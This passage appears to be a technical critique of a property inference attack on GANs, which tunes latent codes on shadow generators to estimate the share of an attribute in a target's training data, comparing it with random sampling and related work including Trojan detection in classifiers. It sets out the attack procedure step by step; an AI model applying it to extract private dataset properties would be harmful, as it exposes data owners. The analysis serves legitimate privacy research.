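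That resemblance may mean that the tuned codes had no special effect on a mismatched target. They would then act as 100 more or less random codes, and the estimates would still centre on whatever share the classifier measures. Averaged over the eight targets at each share, the sampling error of 100 random codes is only about 1.8 points, so the averages would lie close to the line whether or not the optimisation had carried over. The test therefore gives no evidence that mismatched shadows help, though it shows that they do no obvious harm.

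Mismatch between shadow and target models reduces accuracy for classifiers, where the investigator's method depends on the shadows for its answer. Suri and colleagues tested several combinations of shadow and target models on census data. The investigator had to tell a training set that was half female from one with a different share, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy averaged 86.9% when the shadows and the target had similar learning capacity and 72.7% when they did not. With celebrity faces, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the shadows used a ready-made network to process the images and the target did not. Huang and colleagues likewise found that shadows built on the wrong language model could triple the error, though only for one of two training methods. If the optimised codes carried over something specific from the shadow GANs, one would expect the wrong architecture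 and the wrong faces together to reduce accuracy somewhat as well.

### How many shadows are enough

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tuning with 25, 50 and 100 shadows (5, 10 and 20 per share). The average error hardly changed. On T3, the age task, it was 10.2 points with 50 shadows and 10.8 with 100. Elsewhere they report 10.1 points for the same task with the same numbers of shadows and codes, so a difference of 0.6 is within the variation between runs. For most tasks, the average error was slightly lower with 25 shadows.

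The results varied more with few shadow models. With 25, the errors of the middle half of the T3 estimates spanned more than 10 points, so Zhou and colleagues settled on 100. This spread matters more than the average to an investigator with a single target, who gets one estimate and cannot average over 40 targets.

Using four times as many shadows did not lower the average error, which is odd because more shadows helped in Suri and colleagues' experiments on classifiers. There, going from 5 to 400 shadows per candidate share raised accuracy from 73.0% to 89.7% for the share of women in census data, and from 73.9% to 89.2% for celebrity faces. T3 may be a poor task for detecting an improvement, since its error is close to the 12 points that come from always guessing 50%. But the other tasks did not improve either, which suggests that the shadows contribute little information about the share.

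### A true share outside the range

In the main experiments, every target's true share fell within the range covered by the shadow models. Zhou and colleagues also tested 21 targets with a true share of 20%, using shadow models with shares from 30% to 70%. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share for 8 of the 21 targets, and they conclude that the method still works outside the shadow models' range.

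The other 13 estimates missed by more than 2 points, so the median error was also above 2 points. The count of 8 does not show how far off those 13 were. But the 8 estimates within 2 points show that the estimates were not limited to the range covered, because an estimate of 30%, the nearest share covered, would be wrong by 10 points.

A hundred random codes would do about as well, though. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points when the true share is 20%. With a faithful generator and a perfect classifier, the binomial distribution implies that between 6 and 10 of 21 estimates should fall within 2 points of the true share, depending on whether an error of exactly 2 points counts.

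It is also unclear which task this was. The caption to the results assigns the generators to T4, the digit task, but describes their training data as 20% male and 80% female. The difference matters because T4 is much easier than T1, with an average error of 4.9 points compared with 9.8 when using 100 optimised codes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an investigator with no idea of the share could extend the shadows to cover 0 to 100%. With 20 generators at each 10-point step, that means 220 shadows instead of 100. Drawing some random outputs first would narrow the range with less computation. A hundred outputs can estimate a share near 50% to within about 10 points, but drawing them doubles the number of queries if the optimised set has 100 codes.

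### Does the investigator already know the answer?

The method assumes that the auxiliary data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. If this were literally true, the inference would be pointless, because the investigator could count the men in their own collection. Huang and colleagues call the problem "trivial" in this case. They assume instead that the share of items with the property differs between the two distributions, but that items with the property are distributed the same way in both, as are items without it.

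Suri and Evans defend the set-up in similar terms. In their account, the investigator knows the distribution from which everyone's data come, such as photographs of faces, but not how the owner selected from it. The investigator needs only some hypotheses about the share, and can build a shadow training set for each by resampling.

One way to test this defence is to work out how well an investigator would do without the generator. Suppose their own celebrity photographs are 40% male. If they answered 40% for each of the five shares in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, they would be wrong by 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30 points, or 14 on average. The optimised codes' average error on T1 is lower, at 9.8 points, so the generator does add something. But Zhou and colleagues chose those shares without regard to what is common in photographs of celebrities. If an owner had instead trained on 40,000 images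 picked at random from CelebA, an estimate from counting the investigator's own images would be off by about 0.3 points.

On T1, the optimised codes beat the investigator's own count only if the owner's share differs from that count by more than about 10 points and the data match in every other respect. Both conditions could hold for an owner who took a common source and balanced it by gender. The second would probably fail if the owner's share is unusual because the data came from a different source, such as another country or a different kind of photograph. The defence is logically sound, but it covers fewer real cases than the experiments suggest.

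Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, ran a similar check on attribute inference, which means guessing a missing field in a person's record. They compared attacks that used a model with guesses made from the investigator's data alone. In a search for Hispanic patients in hospital records, when the investigator had 5,000 records, 62% of the top 100 candidates were correct without the model and 60% with query access to it. With 50 records, the figures were 24% and 33%, so access to the model helped when the investigator had little data. Someone who can train 100 GANs has a lot of data, but that data can't reveal a share that the owner has deliberately changed.

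Matching data are also hard to assemble. Huang and colleagues wanted to infer how common three kinds of medical complaint were in a set of conversations between patients and doctors. They did not try shadow models on this task because they thought it too difficult to build auxiliary data that matched for several properties at once.

The mismatched shadow models seem to avoid the circularity, since an investigator learns nothing about the share of men in CelebA from having IMDB-WIKI. But random sampling also avoids it, without requiring any shadow models.

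### The cost of 100 shadow generators

Published training times for similar GANs give a rough idea of the computation needed. *Investigating GANsformer* (2023), a replication study, trained StyleGAN2 on images of at most 128 by 128 pixels in about 8 hours on one P100, an older graphics processor (GPU). That run processed 300,000 images, counting repeats. *A unified framework for 21cm tomography sample generation and parameter inference* (2020), an astronomy paper, trained a PGGAN on images of 32 by 256 pixels for 64 hours on four P100s. That run took 440,000 steps of 32 images each, or about 14 million images.

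These figures are equivalent to about 27 and 18 P100-hours per million images. The cloud-computing company Paperspace lists about 4 hours per million for a later version of StyleGAN2 at 128 by 128 pixels. Paperspace recommends the V100, a GPU almost four times as fast as the P100, so the three figures are roughly consistent.

At 4 GPU-hours per million images, training 100 shadows takes about 120 GPU-hours if each processes 300,000 images and about 5,700 if each processes 14 million. On one GPU, this would take between five days and eight months and, at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, cost between $120 and $5,700. The faces in T1 to T3 are smaller, at 64 by 64 pixels, so training on them should cost less, and training on the digits and census records should cost less still. For comparison, if a service charged one cent per output, 2,500 random outputs would cost $25 and reduce the sampling error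 to 1 point.

Each target takes less work if one optimised code set serves many of them. Zhou and colleagues used 100 shadows for 40 targets in each task, or 2.5 per target. Targets can share a set only if they have the same latent dimension and the investigator wants to infer the same property from each. A new property requires resampled training sets and new shadows. Even the five tasks involved three latent dimensions, so an investigator who examines generators from unrelated owners would often have to start again. Sharing suits an owner who checks each new version of one generator before release, or a regulator who screens many generators built with the same software.

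Targets cannot share one set of shadow models if the shadows learn from the target's own outputs, as in Guépin and colleagues' workaround. Forty targets would then take 4,000 shadows instead of 100. Training shadows with less compute would help in either case. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) aims to do this by sharing shadow models through a mixture of experts, a network built from several specialised parts.

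## Optimising the latent codes step by step

Once the shadow generators are ready, the investigator can tune a set of latent codes on them. With a good set, averaging the scores of each shadow's outputs gives the right share for that shadow. The investigator hopes the same codes will also give the right share for the target, which is not used in the tuning.

### The objective

Suppose there are M shadow generators, G₁ to G_M, whose training sets have known shares P₁ to P_M. Let s(x) be the property classifier's score for output x, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident the classifier is that x has the attribute. The mean score of n codes on shadow k is

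m_k = [s(G_k(z₁)) + s(G_k(z₂)) + … + s(G_k(z_n))] / n

Zhou and colleagues look for the codes that minimise

J = L(m₁, P₁) + L(m₂, P₂) + … + L(m_M, P_M)

where the loss L measures how far a mean score is from the known share.

The optimisation changes the input codes and keeps the weights of the shadows and the classifier fixed, whereas ordinary training changes a network's weights to suit its inputs. A set of 100 codes contains 10,000 adjustable numbers on T1 and 51,200 on T2 and T3.

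The objective compares each mean score with the share in the shadow's training set rather than the share in its outputs. In principle, the optimised codes can therefore compensate for errors common to all the shadows. If the classifier always misses a tenth of the men, gradient descent can find codes that produce slightly more men than random ones would. Counting random outputs does not correct for such errors. There is little sign that the correction helped on T3, where the classifier was weakest and the average error was about the same as with random outputs.

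### The gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how J changes when one code moves a little. Take the squared loss, L(m, P) = (m − P)². Code z_i affects m_k through only one of the n terms in the average, so

∂m_k/∂z_i = (1/n) · ∂s(G_k(z_i))/∂z_i

The derivative of (m_k − P_k)² is 2(m_k − P_k) times this. Adding up over the shadows gives

∂J/∂z_i = (2/n) · Σ_k (m_k − P_k) · ∂s(G_k(z_i))/∂z_i

Each step moves z_i a small distance against this gradient. If the mean score on a shadow is too high, m_k − P_k is positive, and the step moves the code towards outputs that look less male on that shadow. If the mean is too low, the step goes the other way. Each step adds the contributions from all the shadows, which often point in different directions.

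The last factor comes from backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. It works backwards from the score through the classifier to the pixels, then through the shadow generator to the code.

A count of positive labels could not replace m_k here. Each label is either 0 or 1 and stays the same when a code moves slightly, unless the output lies at the classifier's decision boundary. The count's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, which would give gradient descent no direction to follow. The score avoids this problem because it changes smoothly.

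Classifiers usually compute the score with a sigmoid, s = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the network's raw output. Its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.24 at a score of 0.6 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Other things being equal, a face that scores 0.6 therefore moves about 24 times as far per step as one that scores 0.99. The descent changes the total mostly by moving faces that are already close to the classifier's boundary.

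If ten outputs each score 0.4, their mean score is 40%, but the classifier labels none of them male. Descent can therefore match a 40% male share with ten androgynous faces instead of four men and six women. An investigator who tunes the codes on scores should also average scores on the target, because switching to a count of labels at the end could give a very different answer. Zhou and colleagues write the objective in terms of the classifier's "prediction", which could mean a score or a label.

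### The procedure

1. Draw n starting codes at random.
2. Run every code through some or all of the shadows, and score the outputs.
3. For each shadow, subtract the known share from the mean score.
4. Backpropagate these differences to the codes, and move each code a small step against the gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling, preferably on shadows kept out of the tuning.
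6. Send the finished set to the target once, score the n outputs and take the mean.

Gradients pass only through the shadows and the classifier, which the investigator runs locally, so latent-input access to the target is enough. Access to the target's gradients would not help this procedure, because computing the target's loss requires its true share, which the investigator is trying to infer. The codes don't depend on the target's outputs, so the investigator can prepare them in advance and submit all 100 together.

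With 100 codes and 100 shadows, one full step takes 10,000 passes through a generator and the classifier, forwards and backwards. Zhou and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which can reduce this number by randomly selecting some of the shadows at each step.

Zhou and colleagues name the descent method and say that the codes start at random, but they leave out the loss function, the step size, the number of steps and the stopping rule. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these settings in the code they link to. The stopping rule matters because 10,000 or more adjustable numbers can probably fit 100 known shares almost perfectly. A very small loss on the shadows is therefore weak evidence that the codes will work on anything else.

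The objective also doesn't keep the codes similar to samples from the prior. A generator learns to produce faces only from such samples, so a code that moves too far from them may produce an image that barely resembles a face.

### An example where tuning works perfectly

A constructed example shows the best that tuning could achieve. Suppose that in every generator a single number in the code, u, determines whether the output is male or female, and that u has a standard Gaussian prior. Generator k produces a man when u is below a threshold t_k, set so that a share P_k of the prior lies below it. Random codes then produce men at the rate P_k, so each generator reproduces its training share.

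We now take ten codes whose values of u lie at the 5%, 15%, 25%, …, 95% quantiles of the prior. The 5% quantile is the value with 5% of the prior below it. The ten values are ±0.13, ±0.39, ±0.67, ±1.04 and ±1.64.

| True share | Threshold | Codes below the threshold | Estimate | Standard error of ten random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.52 | 3 | 30% | 14.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% | 15.8 points |
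| 70% | 0.52 | 7 | 70% | 14.5 points |

The ten chosen codes recover all three shares exactly. For shares in between, the estimate falls on the nearest 10%, so the error is at most 5 points. With 100 codes spaced the same way, the error would be at most half a point, while an estimate from 100 random codes has a standard error of about 5 points.

Gradient descent can find codes like these. Suppose six of the ten codes lie below zero, so that the estimate on a shadow with 50% men is about 60%. To reduce the 10-point difference, gradient descent moves every code upwards, and the codes closest to the threshold move fastest. One of them soon crosses zero, leaving five on each side.

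However, even in this ideal case, the shadows determine the codes only within the range of shares they cover, so the objective does not make the estimate reliable outside that range. Shadows at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% require three codes below the 30% quantile, one in each of the four gaps between thresholds, and three above the 70% quantile. The evenly spaced codes meet these conditions, but so would a set with its three lowest codes bunched together at the 29% quantile. On a target with 20% men, the evenly spaced codes give the correct answer, and the bunched ones give 0%.

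### When the target uses a different coordinate

Suppose that whether the target's output is male or female depends on a different number in the code, w, which is unrelated to u. The shadows' outputs don't depend on w, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random starting value in every code. The ten spaced codes then work no better on the target than ten random codes, and the standard error is back to between 14 and 16 points.

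The result can be worse than random. If the investigator had started every code at w = 0, a target with 30% men would have produced ten women and a target with 70% men would have produced ten men, so both estimates would have been wrong by 30 percentage points.

The target may also use a mixture of u and w. If it produces a man when ρu + √(1 − ρ²)w falls below its threshold, then ρ is the correlation between what the shadows use and what the target uses. The table gives the standard error of the ten spaced codes for a target with 50% men, and the number of purely random codes needed to match it.

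| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Equivalent number of random codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 points | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 points | 25 |
| 0.99 | 5.6 points | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

A correlation of 0.5 helps only as much as two extra codes. Tuning saves many queries only if the target responds to the codes in almost exactly the same way as the shadow models.

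### Why codes should transfer at all

There is no obvious reason for two separately trained GANs to use the same direction in latent space for gender. If every number in a code is an independent draw from the same Gaussian, rotating the code leaves its distribution unchanged. If one generator rotates each code and then does exactly what another generator does, the two will produce different faces from the same code but the same overall distribution of faces. The discriminator receives only the faces, so training does not favour either generator. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, cite this freedom to rotate as the reason GANs map codes to images differently across training runs.

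In the example, two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. At that correlation, the ten spaced codes improve on ten random codes by less than a tenth of a point. With 512 dimensions, the typical correlation is about 0.04.

Measurements confirm that GANs differ in this way. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave pairs of models the same random input and checked whether the two images matched using a copy-detection score. Separately trained diffusion models often produced nearly identical images, but GANs trained on one common set of small photographs did not. The rotation argument shows that two GANs could both learn the true data distribution perfectly and still map every code to different images, although the team takes the mismatch as a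 sign that GANs fail to learn that distribution.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless maintain that codes can transfer between generators whose images are unlike each other. Their evidence is the test with mismatched shadows, but 100 random codes could explain its results equally well. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest the opposite: that two gaps in their main results, at 40% men on T1 and 70% young people on T3, arose because the shadow datasets were too dissimilar from the target datasets for the tuning to work. But those shadows came from the same source as the targets. If a small difference within one source could spoil the codes, switching to another architecture and another collection of faces should have done much more damage.

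If tuned codes do transfer between GANs, the reason is not known. One possibility is that generators organise their latent spaces in similar ways despite the rotation. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) reports that a simple linear map can often convert one face generator's codes into another's, giving faces with much the same pose, colours and background. Locating 150 samples in both spaces is enough to work out the map. This suggests that an investigator could translate codes between generators, but it does not explain how codes could transfer unchanged. Finding the map would also require matching samples from the target, and counting the men in 150 random outputs already gives the share of men with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

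Another conjecture is that generators respond alike if they started from the same weights. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found that shared starting weights had a strong effect in image classifiers. They trained 500 classifiers from one network that had already had a single round of training, and another 500 from separate random weights. Each learned to recognise 25 of 50 possible classes. They then used a simple linear model to predict from a classifier's weights which classes it had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the classifiers that started from the same network and 0.502 for the others, where guessing would score 0.5.

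These results concern the weights of classifiers, so applying them to the latent codes of generators is a guess. If the guess is right, codes should transfer best when the investigator and the owner start from the same public generator. This may be common, since Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 families of related models account for half of the roughly 250,000 models they examined on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A training script that fixes the random seed could also accidentally give shadow and target models the same initial weights, which would make transfer look easier in an experiment than it is against a model someone else trained.

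A third explanation does not require the generators to have anything in common. The average of 100 random codes is never exactly zero, so along any given direction the set leans slightly to one side and produces a few too many or too few men. If each of 100 shadows has its own random direction for gender, tuning on scores would tend to remove the lean along all 100 directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, a set centred along 100 independent directions is centred along every direction, including the target's. In the threshold example with 50% men, centring 100 random codes would reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 3.0 points.

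Real generators are more complicated than a threshold on one direction, so the gain would probably be smaller. On T2 and T3, which have 512 dimensions, 100 shadows also could not cover every direction. More importantly, an investigator can centre the codes without any shadows, by drawing 100 codes at random and subtracting their average from each. If tuned codes work by being centred, the computationally intensive part of the method is unnecessary.

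### Tuned queries for classifiers

Tuning inputs on substitute models to reveal facts about a target is older than its use on GANs. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) applied it to classifiers of handwritten digits. The researchers wanted to use a classifier's answers to infer 12 facts about it, such as its number of layers, its training algorithm and the part of the dataset it had learned from. They trained 10,000 classifiers of various designs, which took 40 days on one graphics processor, and used 5,000 of them to develop their methods.

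In their simplest method, they sent 100 ordinary digit images to each classifier and trained a meta-classifier to infer the 12 facts from the outputs. In another, they tuned a single image so that the classifier's output revealed one fact. One such image made classifiers with a max-pooling layer (which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest values) output "1" and classifiers without one output "0", and it was right 94.8% of the time. Their third method combined the two by tuning 100 images together with the meta-classifier.

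| Method | Queries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 34.9% |
| Tuned image, answer read directly | 1 | 52.7% |
| Random images with a meta-classifier | 100 | 73.4% |
| Tuned images with a meta-classifier | 100 | 80.1% |

Oh and colleagues repeated the random method with 100 different sets of images, and the tuned set beat all of them, so its advantage was not due to an unlucky choice of random images. The tuned method also worked when the targets' designs differed from those of the training models, for example by having more layers. In these cases it kept between 70% and 92% of its margin over guessing.

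Zhou and colleagues cite this work as a way to discover a target's architecture, but their own method also resembles the one that tunes a single image. They get the answer by averaging the outputs, without training a meta-classifier to interpret them.

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used tuned queries to detect Trojans. A Trojaned classifier works normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. For each task, the team trained 2,048 Trojaned and 2,048 clean shadow models. They drew ten queries from a Gaussian and tuned them jointly with a small meta-classifier, using Adam with a step size of 0.001. As in Zhou and colleagues' method, the gradients passed only through the shadow models, and the team ran the target only on the finished queries.

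The detector scored 0.97 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without tuning, the score fell by as much as 30%. Xu and colleagues explain that tuning matters because a Trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so random queries are unlikely to expose the difference. A share of the training set is much easier to estimate from random inputs, since every random face is evidence about it.

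The two projects with classifiers also tuned far fewer numbers per shadow. Oh and colleagues adjusted 100 digit images of 784 pixels each, or 78,400 numbers, using 5,000 shadows, which is about 16 numbers per shadow. Xu and colleagues adjusted about two per shadow, also on digit images. Zhou and colleagues adjusted 100 per shadow on T1 and 512 on T2 and T3. Tuning more numbers per shadow makes it easier to fit quirks of the shadows instead of something the target shares. The comparison is rough because both classifier projects also trained a meta-classifier, and Xu and colleagues got good results with as few as 256 shadows.

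A deeper difference is that a pixel refers to the same position in the image for every classifier, whereas the first number in a latent code can control hair colour in one GAN and the angle of the head in another. The success of tuned images is therefore poor evidence that tuned latent codes will work.

Tuned queries can also be easy to notice. Oh and colleagues point out that their images look unnatural and could alert the target's owner, even though they clip pixel values to the valid range after every step. Zhou and colleagues call their method stealthier than random sampling because it sends fewer queries, which does attract less attention. However, an owner who checks incoming codes could still spot any that are very unlikely under the prior.

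### When learned inputs are worse than random ones

In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found that tuning can make inputs worse. They call the inputs probes, and tune them along with a classifier applied to the outputs. In one of their tasks, each network stores a single picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Given a point's coordinates, the network returns the picture's brightness there. The aim is to identify the type of clothing by querying the network at a limited number of points.

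Directly optimising 64 points gave an accuracy of 0.784. Drawing 64 points at random from a square, and training only the classifier that interprets the answers, gave 0.832. With 128 points, the random ones still did better, at 0.856 compared with 0.808 for the optimised ones. On another benchmark, which involved predicting how well image classifiers perform, optimised images did about as well as random synthetic patterns that look nothing like photographs.

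Kahana and colleagues suspect that the optimised probes overfit, suiting the networks they were tuned on but not new ones. In support of this, they found that the gap in performance between training networks and new networks was largest for directly optimised probes. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the clothing task. Each probe there is a point in a plane, so 64 probes have only 128 adjustable numbers, while the training set has thousands of networks, one for each picture. The descent may instead have left many points in useless places. When the team plotted the optimised points for a similar task with handwritten digits, some were far outside the picture.

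Their remedy is to generate all the probes with a shared network, H, instead of adjusting each probe separately. Each probe is p_i = H(v_i), where v_i is a short list of numbers belonging to that probe. H is a stack of linear layers without the usual non-linear steps between them. Sharing H makes the probes depend on one another, and gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions when linear layers are stacked. Adding the non-linear steps back made H more flexible but increased the overfitting.

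| Probes on the clothing task | 64 probes | 128 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Directly optimised | 0.784 | 0.808 |
| Random | 0.832 | 0.856 |
| Optimised through a shared linear network | 0.861 | 0.877 |

Optimised probes can thus beat random ones, but only by about 0.02 to 0.03 and only with a careful design. Zhou and colleagues adjust every code directly, the approach that did worse than random probes. They could use the shared linear network to reduce overfitting, but part of its benefit for images came from convolutional layers, which favour patterns among neighbouring pixels. That part would not carry over to latent codes, because their numbers have no comparable neighbours.

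The remedy also would not give the inputs a common meaning across models. Kahana and colleagues state that all probing is limited to models whose input and output dimensions mean the same thing in every model. GAN outputs meet this condition because they are always pixels, but by the rotation argument there is no reason to expect that the latent codes do.

### How many probes are enough in theory

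*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many inputs, or probes, are enough to determine a network's behaviour completely. Its main theorem covers networks whose output is an analytic function of the input and the weights, which roughly means smooth everywhere, with no corners. If a family of such networks has q adjustable weights, then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two networks in the family that agree on all of them must agree on every input.

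The reasoning is similar to that for polynomials, where n + 1 points determine a curve of degree n. A family of networks contains infinitely many functions, but only q numbers distinguish them, so a number of measurements proportional to q should be enough to identify each one. Under some further conditions, a suitable meta-classifier can estimate any continuous property of a network to any desired accuracy from the network's outputs on 2q + 1 well-chosen probes.

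The theorem fails for ReLU networks, which are made of straight pieces joined at corners. For any finite set of probes, Sarangi and colleagues construct two ReLU networks that both output zero at every probe but have narrow spikes at different places between the probes. They instead prove the weaker result that, with enough random probes, any network that agrees with the target on all of them is very likely to be close to it on average. The number of probes required grows slightly faster than the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers.

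Zhou and colleagues' image generators use leaky ReLU, a variant that also has corners, so the exact theorem does not apply to them, but it still gives an idea of the scale. The layer sizes in their paper imply that the digit generator on T4 has about 3.4 million weights, so 2q + 1 would be nearly 7 million codes. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is much larger than the number of probes people use in practice. An investigator who wants only one share needs far less information than it would take to determine the whole function.

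The theorem doesn't justify tuning the probes either, because it holds for almost any choice of them. A set drawn at random from a Gaussian would satisfy it with certainty. Sarangi and colleagues instead reduce the number of probes by recording what every hidden layer computes as well as the final output. For a simple analytic network, the number then depends on the width of the widest layer rather than the total number of weights. An investigator with latent-input access cannot do this, because the owner does not expose the hidden layers.

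## Choosing the starting point and checking the search is stable

Tuning latent codes on the same shadow models from different random starts produces different code sets. This matters only if the sets also give different estimated shares for the same target model. Zhou and colleagues checked for this once, on one task. Research on other latent-code searches has examined the starting point in more detail.

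### Why the start can matter

The objective is almost certainly not convex (bowl-shaped). The order of the codes has no effect on the mean score, so shuffling a good set gives another equally good set. If the objective were convex, the average of all the shuffled versions would have to be at least as good. But that average is 100 copies of a single code, and the one face it produces would have to score about 0.3 on shadows with 30% men and 0.7 on shadows with 70%, which is hardly plausible. A well-run descent on a convex objective would reach the same lowest value from any start, but on this one it can settle in a poor local minimum, and the start influences which one.

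Starting every code at zero, the centre of the prior, fails because of the same symmetry. Identical codes have identical gradients, so they would stay identical throughout the search. The finished set would produce the same face 100 times and reveal no more than a single query.

Latent codes also tend to stay near their starting points when the classifier's scores are confident. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, describe this problem in model inversion, which reconstructs what a classifier has learned about a class, such as one person's face. They tune a GAN's codes until the classifier assigns the generated face to that person. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks as the score approaches 1, so most visible changes happen early and features from the starting code tend to remain.

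The share objective can make this worse. Cross-entropy gives a strong gradient when a score is badly wrong, but under the share objective, faces that score close to 0 or 1 hardly move in either direction. Suppose that, on some shadow, 50 of the 100 starting faces score confidently as men, 40 score confidently as women, and ten are ambiguous. Moving only the ambiguous faces can bring the mean score to anywhere between 50% and 60%. If the shadow's true share is 40%, the descent must also change some of the confidently male faces, which takes many more steps. A descent that stops early will leave the share close to its starting value.

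Codes can also drift away from the prior. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, note that a Gaussian code with k numbers has a length of about √k. A T1 code has 100 numbers, so its length is about 10. If it moves 10 units at right angles to itself, its length becomes about 14.1, which the prior practically never produces. Bora and colleagues added a penalty on the code's squared length to the loss and found that this improved their results.

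The most important reason is that the shadows constrain so little. A T2 set has 51,200 adjustable numbers, but the objective depends on them only through 100 mean scores, one for each shadow. Each descent step is a combination of the gradients of these 100 scores, so it can't move the codes in any direction at right angles to all of them. The gradients change as the codes move, but most of each code probably stays much as the investigator drew it. If the target's outputs depend on something that doesn't affect the shadows' scores, the start alone determines those outputs.

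### The five-start experiment

Zhou and colleagues used T2, the share of men among Asian faces, to test whether the starting point matters. They tuned five sets of codes from five random starts, sent each set to the targets, and plotted its average estimate for the targets at each share of men. The five curves lie close together, and for targets with 70% men, the averages ranged from 63.2% to 65.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the starting point has no obvious effect, and cite this as one reason to consider tuned codes more stable than random ones.

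The experiment shows that the average estimate on T2 hardly depends on the random start, but as in the test with mismatched shadows, averaging over eight targets would produce much of this agreement without any tuning. If an investigator fed five sets of 100 random codes to eight generators whose outputs are 64% male, and their outputs were independent of one another, the five averages would typically span about 4 points. The observed span was 2 points, and random codes would produce a span that small about one time in twelve.

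Someone with a single target needs to know how much its estimate depends on the starting point, which the averages don't show. If a new starting point raises the estimate for four targets and lowers it by the same amount for the other four, the average doesn't change.

The five averages span 2 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between starting points. If a change of start shifts all eight targets together, this figure applies to each target. If it shifts each target independently, the figure for one target is √8 times as large, or about 2.4 points. Five values are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figures could be nearly three times as large.

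Even so, the starting point is probably not the main source of error. The average error on T2 was 7.2 points with 100 tuned codes. If each new starting point produced new errors of that size, the five averages would typically span about 7 points.

All five averages are also too low, by 4.8 to 6.8 points. Pooling the five sets would still leave an error of 5.2 to 6.4 points, and more restarts would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

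The property classifier may be responsible, since Zhou and colleagues suspected that it was missing men, but tuning should correct for such errors. Either the descent never reached 70% on the shadows with 70% men, or it did and the correction did not carry over to the targets. The final scores on the shadows would show which happened, but Zhou and colleagues do not report them.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond T2. On T3, where the classifier is much weaker, ambiguous faces may be more common and the descent may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues also tried only random starts, not alternatives such as reusing a set tuned for a different property.

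### How much the start matters in other searches

A search for a single output can be very stable. Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, generated images from known codes and tested whether gradient descent could recover the codes from the images. Their GAN used codes of 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. From random starts, gradient descent recovered the code almost exactly in 98% of 1,000 trials. Clipping the numbers to that range raised this only to 98.4%, because some numbers got stuck at −1 or 1. When they instead replaced any number that left the range with a new random value, every trial succeeded. They also ran 1,000 searches for the code of one image that the GAN had not produced. On average, the resulting codes were less than a thousandth as far apart as random codes.

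The start hardly matters there because each image has thousands of pixel values to determine only 100 numbers. Bora and colleagues instead reconstructed images from incomplete measurements, such as 500 random weighted sums of a face's 12,288 pixel values. They ran ten starts of 1,000 steps each for handwritten digits and two starts of 500 steps each for faces, and kept the result that best matched the measurements. *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) describes several restarts and hundreds or thousands of steps as typical for this kind of search.

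Bora and colleagues can keep the best of several restarts because they have measurements of the image they want to reconstruct. In share inference, the investigator doesn't know the target's true share and so can't tell which restart came closest to it. The best substitute is to compare the restarts on shadow models that weren't used in the tuning.

Bora and colleagues also checked how much of their error came from the search. They first reconstructed images that the generator itself had produced, so that a perfect code was certain to exist, and the descent came very close with few measurements. On real faces, the error was 0.028 per pixel with 500 measurements and still 0.020 when the search used every pixel. They conclude that most of the error arises because the generator cannot produce the real face. More restarts would not reduce this error, just as they would not remove the shared error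 on T2.

The starting point matters most when the data barely constrain the answer. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a classifier's training images from its weights. They adjusted a set of candidate images until training on those images would give the same weights. In the simplest case, each candidate has 3,072 adjustable numbers, but the classifier turns it into a single output. The search returned the true training images when they started from those, noise when they started from noise, and the same photographs when they started from photographs the classifier had never seen. The weights matched closely in all three cases.

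Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) explain why for a closely related method in *No Prior, No Leakage*. They prove that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many sets of candidates can fit a trained network perfectly. One way to construct such a set is to replace a training point with two points, one on either side of it, that leave the fit unchanged. In an experiment, they trained a network on 500 points from a sphere of radius 1 and started the candidates on spheres of various radii. The reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from 1, but the final loss was always between 330 and 332, so it could not be used to identify the bad runs.

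Tuning codes to estimate a share is more promising than this measure suggests. T2 has 512 adjustable numbers for every shadow, but the investigator wants only an average. If a search for one face ends in the wrong place, the result is useless, whereas one bad code in a set of 100 changes the estimate by at most 1 point. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, and a huge number of different sets share the same correct average. This is probably why the T2 averages agree although the codes behind them must differ. Errors from the classifier or the shadows affect all 100 codes, so they do not cancel.

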